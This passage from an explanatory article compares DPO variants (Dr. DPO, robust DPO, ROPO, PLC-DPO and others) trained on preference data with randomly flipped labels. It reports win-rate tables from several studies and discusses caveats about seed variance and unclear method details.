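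A much simpler rule, which multiplies each pair's DPO loss by σ(u) and needs no second network, came close to the learned weights in several settings. If training treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient, the gradient weight is σ(u)σ(−u). The sigmoid loss has the same weight, and so does Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, apart from a factor shared by the whole batch. In line with this, the simple rule and Dr. DPO had similar win rates against DPO on summaries at the three flip rates: 55.0%, 61.5% and 49.4% for the simple rule, and 55.4%, 60.9% and 49.6% for Dr. DPO.

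### How the methods compare

The experiment by Qu and colleagues in which DPO outperformed IPO also compared ordinary DPO with several other methods trained on the same flipped data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won minus the percentage it lost. Each cell gives the figure for Reddit summaries first, then the figure for Anthropic dialogues.

| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
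|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | −21.9 / −20.8 | −24.4 / −20.9 | −14.8 / −9.3 |
| Robust DPO | 32.9 / 25.3 | 41.4 / 32.5 | 41.1 / 22.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.4 / 40.1 | 51.8 / 44.0 | 36.5 / 23.6 |
| Meta-reweighting | 47.6 / 44.9 | 52.6 / 60.8 | 49.5 / 24.0 |

Conservative DPO performed worse than ordinary DPO in every comparison, as it had in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments. Its finite stopping point protects against long training on single labels, but these runs lasted one epoch, and its smaller gradient matters more in a short run. Robust DPO and Dr. DPO both performed much better than ordinary DPO. Meta-reweighting's advantage over Dr. DPO was small in four of the six settings.

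Cho and colleagues published a larger comparison in August 2026 that included two collections of preference pairs, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, whose original labels they consider comparatively clean. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method and measured the resulting model's win rate against one trained with ordinary DPO on the same labels, averaged over three benchmarks. A win rate of 50 means no difference.

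| Method | Nectar, original labels | Nectar, 20% flipped | Nectar, 30% flipped | ORPO-mix, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 48.3 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 41.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 51.9 |
| RE-PO | 46.0 | 49.4 | 55.1 | 49.8 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 69.5 |

ROPO and PLC-DPO were clearly ahead at a flip rate of 30%, while RE-PO, which also estimates whether each label is right, did about as well as Dr. DPO. Ordinary DPO, the opponent, got worse as noise increased, so the rising win rates of ROPO and PLC-DPO don't show that they improved. ROPO's caution hurt its performance on the original Nectar labels, where it won only 25.9% of comparisons, while PLC-DPO matched DPO.

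The low figures for rDPO conflict with the earlier results, in which robust DPO recovered a reward of 0.99 with 40% of labels flipped and beat ordinary DPO at every flip rate that Qu and colleagues tried. The tasks differ, and the film reviews were much easier to judge than open-ended chat. It is also unclear which method Cho and colleagues ran, because they attribute "rDPO" to a paper on correcting DPO for response length and don't report the value of ε. The figure of 48.1 is therefore not good evidence against Chowdhury and colleagues' method.

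Cho and colleagues tested their own method, as did the teams led by Chowdhury, Kim and Qu. Cho's team trained each method once in most comparisons and used a reward model as the judge. In a check with three random seeds on the original UltraFeedback labels, PLC-DPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 7.0 points, depending on the benchmark. Its leads over ROPO of 3.0 points on Nectar and 0.8 points on ORPO-mix could easily be due to chance. On ORPO-mix with 20% of labels flipped, ROPO led 62.0 to 60.5. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged models trained on the original UltraFeedback labels, PLC-DPO and ROPO were almost level on AlpacaEval 2, at 56.8 and 56.5.

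Both comparisons flipped labels at random, without favouring long, fluent or familiar responses. A model can best use the correct majority of labels to recognise the wrong ones when errors are random in this way, so the results don't show how well either ROPO or PLC-DPO would work when annotators share a bias.
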